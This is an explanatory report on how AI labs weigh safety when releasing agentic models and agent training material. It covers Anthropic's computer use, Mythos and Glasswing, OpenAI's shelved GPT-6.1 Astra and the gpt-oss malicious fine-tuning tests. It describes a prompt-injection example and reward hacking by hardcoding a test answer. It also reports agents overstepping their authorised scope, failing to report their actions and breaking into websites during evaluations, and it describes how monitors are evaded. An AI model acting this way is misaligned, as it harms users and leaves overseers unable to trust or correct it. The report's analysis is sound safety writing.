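# How AI labs weigh safety when they release agentic models and agent training data

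## What a lab releases when it releases an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or other software. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable language models, release agents in several forms. Some sell access to a model that stays on their own servers. Others publish the model for download, or publish software, records and practice tasks that other people can use to build their own agents. Every form of release helps downstream developers (anyone outside the lab who builds on, retrains or deploys what it released) to make more autonomous systems. The lab keeps more control over some forms than others, and it can never take some of them back, so it has to judge safety before the release.

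### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot returns text and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent acts on its own output. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies tools, a memory and a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and passes back the result, and the model writes the next command, until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. A person can catch a chatbot's mistake before acting on it, but an agent's wrong command has already run by the time anyone reads it. The same model can be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the shift from chatbots to agents as a move from systems that generate outputs to systems that act, with more autonomy and less human oversight.

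The model itself is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Much of the argument about release is about who has a copy of the weights.

### Access to the model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review that drew on more than 100 experts. It describes a range of access, from fully closed models, which nobody outside the lab can use, to fully open ones, whose weights, training data and code are free to download and use without restriction.

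Hosted access lies towards the closed end. The model runs on the lab's or a cloud provider's servers, and outsiders reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. A downstream developer can build a scaffold around the API and sell the result as an agent without ever holding the weights. The lab keeps many controls over the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists customer identity checks, monitoring for misuse and enforcement of usage rules. The lab can also patch or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. However, a provider sees only part of what its customers do with the model, and it cannot recall text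 the model has already produced, which a customer can save and use to train another model.

Some labs also offer a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, and the lab trains a separate version of the model on them and keeps it on the lab's servers. The lab can inspect the examples, test the new version and switch it off. Customers can still use the service to tamper with the model's safety training, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated such attacks through fine-tuning services.

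With open weights, the lab publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download, run, retrain and pass on the model. Many people call such models "open source", but the release usually lacks the training data and much of the code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The lab has almost no control after release. It can ship a content filter with the weights, but users can leave it out. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can ask hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove the files, which will stop many casual users but not anyone who has kept a copy. A licence can forbid certain uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that licences restrict users very much, and cite the alleged military use of Meta's models in China despite an explicit ban. Open weights, in their phrase, come with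 "no undo button", whereas a lab that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

Not everyone can run or retrain the largest models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese lab Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that doing so takes substantial computing power and skill. They therefore expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse of these models.

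### Scaffolds, trajectories and environments

A lab can also release parts that others use to build agents. One such part is a scaffold, which is ordinary software that a developer can connect to a hosted or downloaded model. OpenHands is a widely used open-source scaffold. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used it to give their agent four tools: a file editor, a terminal, a tool for longer reasoning between actions, and a tool for declaring the task finished. A lab that publishes a scaffold can issue updates but cannot remove copies that others have already downloaded. If the scaffold depends on the lab's own hosted model, the lab can still cut off access to that model.

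A trajectory is a step-by-step record of an agent's work on a task, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and the tools' outputs. In the invented example below, the agent is given the task "One test in this shop's pricing code fails. Find the cause and fix it."

| Step | Reasoning | Action | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I should see the failure before changing anything. | Run all tests | 11 pass, 1 fails: a 10% discount on an order of 200 should give 180, but the code gives 190 |
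| 2 | The discount took off 10 instead of 20. I'll look at the function that computes it. | Open the pricing file | The function returns `price - percent` |
| 3 | It subtracts the percentage as if it were money. The older test missed this because it uses a price of 100, where both methods give 90. | Change the line to `price * (100 - percent) / 100` | File saved |
| 4 | I need to check that nothing else broke. | Run all tests | 12 pass |
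| 5 | The fix is complete. | Submit the change | Task closed |

Real trajectories are longer. Most of those that Ludwig and colleagues recorded with a working test environment run 20 to 60 turns, and a dataset may hold hundreds of thousands of trajectories. Nothing in the table is secret or harmful. Such records are valuable because a model can learn habits from many of them, such as reproducing the failure first and running the tests again at the end. Outsiders also find other uses for the records. *SWE-Critix* (2026) used an open collection of 258,000 coding trajectories, of which 155,000 had passed their tests and 103,000 had failed, to train a model that judges other agents' work. After the download, the lab cannot see or stop these uses, and deleting the files would not change a model that has already learned from them.

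An environment is a simulated or sandboxed workplace where an agent can practise or be tested on a task, and a verifier is the program or model that checks whether the agent completed it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a packaged coding environment that contains a problem statement, a runnable copy of the code, a reference solution and a verifier. For the invented task, these would be the sentence quoted above, the shop's code with the bug still in it, the corrected line and the twelve tests. The package also has to respond to whatever the agent tries. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) includes feedback channels and rules for how each action changes the state in its list of what an environment must supply.

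Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe three uses for an environment. A developer can train a model in it by trial and error, measure a model with it, or let a model solve the tasks and keep the successful trajectories as examples. An environment stays useful longer than a trajectory because a trajectory records only one model's attempt at a task, while any model can use the environment, including stronger ones that appear years later. The lab has no control over either after publishing it.

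### How training turns this material into an agent

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the trajectories it is given. The training program adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the same reasoning and commands at the same point in each trajectory. Ludwig and colleagues exclude the tools' replies from what the model has to reproduce, so that it learns to choose actions rather than to predict what the terminal will print.

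In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times without an example to copy, the verifier scores each attempt, and the training program makes the behaviour behind the better scores more likely. Common methods compare attempts with one another, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. The verifier also has to be hard to cheat. In the invented task, an agent could write a line that returns 180 whenever the price is 200, and all twelve tests would pass. Engineers call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain consulted consistently named resistance to it as a key mark of quality.

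Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. It often overlaps with supervised fine-tuning, since imitating a strong agent's trajectories is distillation. Bengio and colleagues observe that distillation cannot directly improve the best models, because it needs a teacher, but that it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models. Others can therefore reproduce some of a model's capabilities by training on its outputs, even if its weights are never released.

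### Marginal and absolute risk

Labs that publish weights often justify the decision by its marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Absolute risk is the total risk from a capability once it is available, whoever released it first. The two can come apart. Write R₀ for the risk today and m₁, m₂ and so on for what each later release adds. After n releases the absolute risk is

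R₀ + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

and every m may be small enough to approve while the sum is not. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends considering both measures for this reason: a series of releases could carry open models to a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that a shared baseline is hard to establish. A lab will find a smaller increase in risk if it compares its model with the best open model already available than if it compares it with a search engine. If two labs hold equally capable models, whichever publishes second can report a marginal risk near zero, although the total risk is the same in either order. The measure is still useful, because withholding a model does little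 good when people can already download an equivalent. But it applies to a single release and is little help in judging how risk changes over a series of releases.

### Four concerns

Deliberate misuse is the most familiar worry. A chatbot can explain how to break into a computer, but an agent can also attempt it. Researchers measure this with the harmful completion rate, the share of harmful test tasks that an agent carries out, which some papers call the attack success rate. Labs train models to refuse such tasks, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to disable safeguards. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", the usual label for models altered to stop refusing,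 returns more than 8,000 models. These counts show that the alteration is easy, but they are weak evidence of how much harm has followed. The developer can't easily find out, because it can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

An agent can cause harm even when its user has no bad intent. It may misread an instruction, follow a malicious one hidden in a web page, or pursue its goal in a way its user would have forbidden. The United Nations panel says that the risk of losing control grows as people give systems more agency, and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will obey their instructions. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than a closed release would. Both can be right, since the panel describes the absolute risk of agents and the framework covers the risk that publishing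 the weights adds. Openness does make flaws harder to fix after an accident. A lab can correct a hosted model for all its customers at once, while a flaw in a popular open model remains in every product whose developer hasn't updated it.

Retraining can also remove a model's safety behaviour by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard evaluations often miss the change. Trajectories and environments with nothing objectionable in them could therefore still produce a less careful agent. Responsibility can also be unclear when one company trained the base model, another published the trajectories and a third combined them, because each may have assumed that another was checking the result.

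A release can also speed up AI progress for everyone. Careful and careless developers can use released trajectories and environments equally well to build the next generation of agents. Agents also increasingly help with AI research itself. The United Nations panel cites a report that AI developers generate 75% of their new code with AI, and adds that some forecasters expect this use of AI to build AI to speed up further advances and make control harder. On this view, a release can do harm even without misuse or accidents, because it shortens the time left to work out safeguards. This risk is the hardest of the four to measure, since no single dataset or model will visibly change the pace of progress. People who think faster progress is good will count it as a benefit.

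### What openness offers

Outside scrutiny is the benefit most closely tied to safety. With the weights, auditors can search for bugs and biases, compare the lab's claims with how the model behaves, and attack the model with the same tools an adversary would have. Bengio and colleagues add that having more testers makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a serious flaw.

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and some of it requires the model's parameters, which an API does not provide. Agent research also needs training material. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes the industry's unreleased infrastructure as a prohibitive barrier for most academic groups, and presents an open alternative of 45,320 coding environments with the scripts that build and grade them. The whole project, including sampling trajectories, cost about $1.47 million, a rough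 indication of what a university group saves by downloading the results.

Open weights also affect competition. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies can do it. With open weights, a small firm can start from a finished model and adapt it for legal drafting, for example, or for a minority language the big labs have neglected. Tse and colleagues see this as a counterweight to the concentration of AI in a handful of firms and countries, but it is only a partial one, because the small firm still depends on somebody else having paid for the base model.

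More than 70 companies argued in an open letter in July 2026 that people who protect computer systems need tools as good as the attackers'. CBS News reports that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an exploit and blocked its attempts to reverse-engineer the attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the work. Zhang is less confident that broad access favours defenders overall, because an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to cover every opening. AI tools are also not yet reliable enough for defenders to trust them in the systems that attackers most want to reach. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a locked-down model can fail a legitimate defender, but it doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has the weights.

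User control matters most where data is sensitive or internet connections are poor. A hospital can run an open-weight agent on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building, and a clinic without reliable internet can run one offline. A business that holds the weights can also keep using a version that works for as long as it likes, because the lab cannot recall them. If it builds its agent on a hosted model instead, it has to accept the provider's decisions about updates, rules and withdrawal.

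## Anthropic's computer use tool and other agents offered only as a hosted service

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic began letting outside developers use its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to operate a computer. The model stayed on the servers of Anthropic and two cloud providers, so Anthropic kept most of the controls that come with hosted access. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to introduce this skill before the models behind it became dangerous. Two years later, both Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back some of their agents, which helps test that reasoning.

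### What the model could do

Before computer use, developers had mostly built special tools to suit the model. Computer use let Claude work with ordinary software through the screen, as a person does. The developer's program sends Claude a task and a screenshot. Claude works out how many pixels the cursor must move to reach the right button, and replies with a command to click or type. The program carries out the command and sends back a new screenshot. The software blogger Willison (2024) noted on launch day, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, that developers had to supply the computer themselves. Anthropic could stop sending commands, but it did not control the machine that ran them.

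Anthropic says in *Developing a computer use model* that it trained Claude to use computers on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. Its researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude applied the skill to other software. Claude still performed poorly on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in real desktop and web applications. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* reports that Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks when allowed 15 steps and 22% when allowed 50, while people complete about 72%. During one recorded demonstration, Claude clicked the button that stopped the recording, and the footage was lost. In another, it stopped working on a coding task and looked at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

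Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes the computer use tool as a public beta, released early to get feedback from developers, and advises them to start with low-risk tasks. It also reports that six companies, including Asana, DoorDash and Replit, were already trying the tool on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps.

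### Risks and safeguards at launch

Anthropic's testers looked for ways customers might abuse the tool. They listed opening accounts and spreading content in bulk, getting past age checks, and filling in forms abusively, but judged none of these dangers imminent. The company built classifiers (models that sort material into categories) to detect when a customer was using the tool and whether harm was occurring. A US election was two weeks away, so Anthropic also monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites.

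The other main worry was prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains a line telling AI agents to open the user's email and forward the latest messages. The agent may obey, because it receives both the user's request and the attacker's line as text to interpret. Computer use gave attackers more places to hide instructions, since they could put them in anything on the screen, including a picture.

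Anthropic trained the model on examples of these attacks and recommended that developers also run the agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer walled off from the real one), limit its access to sensitive data, restrict the websites it could visit and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks. This advice was sound, but it left much of the protection to developers, and Anthropic had little way to check whether they followed it.

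In Anthropic's published tests, the new model correctly refused 89.2% of a set of toxic chat prompts, down from 96.4% for its predecessor, but it also wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts. Anthropic's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, found overall harm rates similar to the predecessor's or slightly better. These tests mostly covered what the model will write. The addendum doesn't report how often Claude completes harmful tasks when it controls a computer, so outsiders could not judge that risk.

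### The case for releasing early

Anthropic's argument rests on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version to September 2023 and the second to October 15, 2024, a week before the computer use launch. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and at that time Level 2 was the baseline for every model the company offered. As Anthropic later explained, Level 2 includes training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and protecting the model weights from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 requires defences that can withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. A model needs Level 3 once it reaches certain capability thresholds, or if the company cannot yet show that it is far enough below them.

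Anthropic concluded that computer use did not raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet above Level 2. For weapons, computer use adds little if the model lacks the necessary knowledge. For cyberattacks, existing tools could already do most of what Claude could do through computer use, and a novice who needed an agent to run attack scripts would probably lack the knowledge to pose an extreme threat. For autonomy, the company was monitoring software engineering skill, which doesn't depend on controlling a computer through its screen. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested the model before its release, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed it independently, but Anthropic itself chose the safety level.

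Anthropic expected later models to need Level 3 or 4 safeguards because they would pose catastrophic risks, and thought computer use might make those risks worse. It therefore judged that adding computer use while models still needed only Level 2 safeguards was probably better than adding it for the first time to a much more dangerous model, because it could start working on the safety problems "before the stakes are too high".

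"Stakes" here means the risk of catastrophe. An agent that forwards a user's private email to a stranger still does real harm at Level 2, and under this argument some harm of that kind is acceptable for the sake of learning. The period of low stakes was also short. In May 2025, seven months after the beta began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the extra protection, but was no longer confident enough to release it without that protection.

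### The tool since 2024

Computer use is now an ordinary commercial product. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Claude Computer Use With Browser Access, Skills and File Storage*, reported that it left beta in August 2026. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a companion browser tool that reads a web page's structure as well as its image, and says that customers can now use computer use for work covered by US health privacy law. One customer reports that its longest insurance claims workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the company's Fable 5.2 model a score of 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 14.9%, which came from a different version of the benchmark, but the agent is plainly much less clumsy than it was in 2024.

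Prompt injection remained a problem after the beta. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* still warns developers that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Classifiers now scan each screenshot for suspicious instructions and, if they flag one, steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Customers can ask Anthropic to switch this protection off if it doesn't suit them, for example because no person is supervising the agent, although unsupervised agents need the protection most.

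Anthropic has also shifted some oversight of its agents from people to software. In 2024 it recommended a human in the loop for sensitive tasks. It first offered its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, as a pilot in 2025 while it worked on defences against prompt injection. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the agent is now open to every paying subscriber, works through the user's existing logins and can act without asking for approval each time. A classifier checks each action before the agent takes it.

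### Did early release help?

Outsiders used the product for almost two years before it left beta. In that time, Anthropic added a layer of defence and widened access to the browser agent in stages. This roughly matches the argument for releasing early. It is less clear how much the public beta contributed, because Anthropic's staff had identified prompt injection before the launch and might have learned much of the same from a closed trial with a few dozen companies. The company also doesn't keep a full record of what happens. By default, it deletes customers' screenshots within 30 days, and it does not train on commercial customers' data unless they agree or report the material themselves.

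The argument's other half concerns sudden jumps. If strong language models exist and few people have tried to make agents from them, a small investment in scaffolds and training could later produce a large leap, at a time when the models are more dangerous. Early work on agents uses up the easy improvements and gives regulators and safety researchers a truer picture of what models can do. It can even buy time. Suppose a release brings agent progress forward by one day now, and because the easy improvements have gone, slows it by r days later, when AI is more powerful. Suppose also that a day for preparation is worth v times as much then as it is now. On timing alone, the release is worth making if

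r × v > 1

If r is one half, a later day has to be worth more than twice a present one. That is plausible, because safety researchers can study real failures once powerful systems exist, and governments react to what they can see. But nobody has a good way to measure r or the relative value of a later day, and r could be close to zero. Investment today also leaves developers with better tools, trained engineers and paying customers, which help them exploit the next strong model faster.

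Early release also creates demand. A company that has handed its claims processing to an agent will want a better agent next year and will object if the lab withdraws the old one. Rivals learn that the approach works and that customers will pay for it, even if the lab publishes nothing about its methods. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress. But a product launch can attract more investment than a paper, even if it reveals less technical detail.

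The weight this deserves depends on what other developers would have done anyway. OSWorld already existed in October 2024, and the next-best system working from screenshots scored 7.8% on it, so other developers were already working on such agents. Anthropic probably brought computer-using agents forward by months rather than years. By late 2026 its rivals had nearly caught up. In Anthropic's own comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 81.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5% on the same part of OSWorld 2.1.

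Some people also favour agents built from language models because a person can read their steps, which they believe makes these agents safer than a single opaque system of equal capability. Computer use only partly fits that description, because anyone can watch the cursor move, but Anthropic trained the skill into the weights, where people can't read it. The more developers train agents on whole tasks and reward only the result, the less the training encourages steps that people can follow.

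On balance, the release looks defensible for that model, which failed at most tasks and could add little to a serious attack. That argument does not automatically apply to a stronger model, and the release did not prevent a jump in capability, which came in 2026 through coding skill. The 2024 analysis of cyberattacks had assumed that a novice with an agent would still lack expertise, but by 2026 a model could supply it.

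### Monitoring and account bans

A lab that hosts its model can take safety measures after release as well as before it. Just before the computer use launch, Anthropic described the monitoring it planned for its Level 3 models. Classifiers would check prompts and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. A model that was cheap to run would then scan the traffic again, more slowly, and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model for closer analysis. People would judge the hard cases. The company would retrain the classifiers when someone found a new way around the safeguards.

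The lab can act on what it finds by refusing a request, limiting a customer's access or closing the account. A ban is quick and needs no court or regulator, but it applies to an account rather than a person, so a determined user can open another under a different name or go through an intermediary. (Anthropic itself listed bulk account creation as a way to abuse computer use.) Identity checks make this harder but also put off honest customers. A ban also can't recover outputs that a customer has already saved, which matters because Anthropic accuses several Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's answers.

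Monitoring is also limited by how much of the task the lab can see. An agent that fills in a hundred forms may be helping a charity or committing fraud, and the screenshots can look the same. An attacker can split a job between accounts so that no single piece looks suspicious. Banning accounts doesn't help against prompt injection, because the account holder is the victim.

Privacy commitments also limit monitoring, because a lab cannot review records it has agreed not to keep. By default, Anthropic requires customers of its Mythos models to let it keep data for 30 days for safety monitoring. For organisations that do not want Anthropic to keep copies, it is preparing a system that runs automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

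### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. It published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a model card for a model it did not offer commercially. Anthropic gave cybersecurity as its reason for withholding the model. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the announcement, in which the company wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

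Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. The company says the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. If the partners could repair these flaws before attackers had a comparable model, the model's ability to find them would do more good than harm. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

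*Project Glasswing*, an outside summary of the model's system card, says that classifiers monitored the partners' use for abuse but did not block their requests. That makes sense for people whose job is to attack their own software, but it means that safety depended mostly on which partners were chosen. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each first had to meet the company's security requirements, according to 9to5Mac (2026). Every addition helps another defender but also creates another place from which access could leak. Critical software maintained by a few volunteers is the hardest to reach this way, because those volunteers are less likely to be considered as partners.

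Anthropic said that it would offer models of this class to all customers once it had stronger cyber safeguards, and it did so by releasing the same underlying model as two products. The public gets Claude Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or weaken its work in risky areas, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A lab cannot make that split with open weights, because anyone who downloaded the public version could try to remove the safeguards and get the restricted version.

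The arrangement has drawbacks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Customers can also lose access because of decisions made elsewhere, as they did when US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 until the government approved its return for a set of US organisations. Any head start is also temporary, and open-weight models have since caught up on some tests.

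### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about the agent's own behaviour. Earlier that month, it had released GPT-6 Astra, a model that operates software and handles long tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* cites reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than earlier versions and did not tell users about actions it had or hadn't taken.

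Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle, which developers call laziness, is useless, but one that pushes through every obstacle may do things nobody authorised. An agent stopped by a password prompt, for example, can ask the user for the password or search the computer for it. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. These two faults are worse together, because a user can't correct overstepping that the agent doesn't report.

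Any lab, including one that publishes weights, can decide not to release a model. Hosting made that decision easier for OpenAI because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra while it worked on a replacement, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. If the fault had come to light after release, OpenAI could still have withdrawn the model, as it had done with the flattering version of GPT-4o. That option matters because testers can easily miss deception.

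The decision protected customers, but an unreleased model can still do damage if the lab gives it tools and an internet connection. ITPro reports that OpenAI's agents had recently broken into an Australian health statistics site, US government websites and Hugging Face, and that these incidents mostly happened during internal evaluations. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally.

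### Anthropic's November pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company's safeguards were not strong enough to prevent potential misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company is holding some models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) connects the decision to his broader view that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

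This kind of condition makes sense only for a hosted model, where the lab runs the misuse detection itself. Hosting also let Anthropic keep selling its existing models during the pause. Fable 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier.

In the same announcement, Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November to January and said it would try waiting 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the delays costly and said that no safety incident had prompted the postponement. These measures address the speed of AI development. Pausing a release does little to slow development if the lab keeps using the new model to build its successor.

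Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the training delay, because the company set the original date and will decide when its safety work is good enough. The post concedes that Anthropic also mentioned a training delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, though Anthropic still decides how long it lasts. The release pause is easier to check than the training delay because outsiders can see whether a new model has gone on sale.

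Anthropic says it competes at the frontier partly to show that responsible practices are possible and to draw other labs into adopting them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example also draws other labs into racing towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. The 2024 release of the computer use beta is consistent with both accounts. Anthropic published risk assessments and advice on safe use with it, but the release also showed competitors that an agent that operates a computer could attract customers.

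Amodei's essay goes beyond voluntary restraint and calls for mandatory outside testing, legal limits on using new models to build their successors, and risk assessments that cover the models a lab uses internally. Those assessments would apply to a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which a lab can withhold from every customer and still run on its own machines.

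## OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Code World Model: tests before open weights

A lab that releases open weights has to do almost all of its safety work before the release. In August and September 2025, OpenAI and Meta each released an open-weight model that can work as an agent, and each published the tests behind its decision. OpenAI retrained its model to be as dangerous as possible and tested the result. Meta tested its model without retraining it and compared it with open models that people could already download. Both concluded that their release would add little risk.

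### What OpenAI set out to test

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. Both are designed for agentic work and can search the web, run Python code and call other software, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The larger model runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that more safety tests were necessary.

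*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports tests of gpt-oss-120b after malicious fine-tuning, the paper's term for retraining the model as an attacker might. Labs had usually estimated the danger of an open model by measuring how often it refused harmful requests. The paper objects that a refusal rate describes only the published model, which an attacker can retrain before using.

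OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch. In their tests, the researchers used OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match.

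The difference in cost between retraining a model and building one may be smaller than it sounds. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The need for expertise and data and the cost of failed attempts probably hold such an attacker back more than the price of the final run.

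OpenAI found that further training could bring gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its abilities. Most of the study is about how much more dangerous the model became after extra training in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks, defines a capability as "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, this means the model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, one of its strongest hosted models at the time, because it had judged o3 to be below High in both subjects.

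### The cybersecurity experiment

OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver typically breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal with security tools installed and had a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test.

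After the training, the score on professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed three percentage points below o3's, according to the model card. The researchers also had the model imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and built a scaffold in which the agent picked the best of several possible next steps, but neither added more than four points. The browser helped little, since the agent didn't try to browse 74% of the time and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

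A harder test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out an attack in several linked steps. In one of them, the agent has to break into an online shop by moving from machine to machine. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints, although OpenAI rates four of the five ranges as easy. The study suggests that some models had some success with hints, while the model card reports that none solved a range even then. The study's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's results are for the released one, which may explain the difference.

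An attacker can also try again. The researchers estimated that the retrained model would need 367 tries per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. They got this number by fitting a curve to the success rates they had measured:

success rate after k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single try works, and α reflects how much each new try differs from the earlier ones. If α is 1, the tries are independent. In an invented example where p is 5%, 27 independent tries give a 75% chance of success. If the agent tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.56, it needs about 360 tries to reach the same chance. The researchers call their own estimate naive, and an extrapolation like this could be well off. The practical risk also depends on the target. Someone who searches open-source code for flaws on a private machine can make hundreds of attempts, while someone attacking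 a live system would probably set off alarms long before then.

All of these numbers describe models from the middle of 2025, and they aged quickly: Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview only eight months later.

### When the missing skill is general

Most of the agent's failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, made errors in its tool calls, underused the hints it received and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI's researchers thought this explained why security training added so little. The model had already been trained extensively in general agent skills, and they did not expect extra training in a narrow area to improve those skills much.

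The finding also raises a concern. If general skill is what holds the model back, the training most likely to make it a better attacker is ordinary training in patient, well-organised work with tools. Many downstream developers want that training for honest reasons, such as fixing software bugs, and some publish the improved model. An attacker could wait for one of these models, download it and add a little security training, after other people had paid for most of the work.

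OpenAI's experiment doesn't cover this route well. The researchers acknowledge that harmless training can produce dangerous skills as a by-product, but for cybersecurity they trained the model on security challenges and did not try long, broad agent training. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI had not asked METR to consider such a case. People normally use open models this way, and only the last person in the chain needs to have bad intent.

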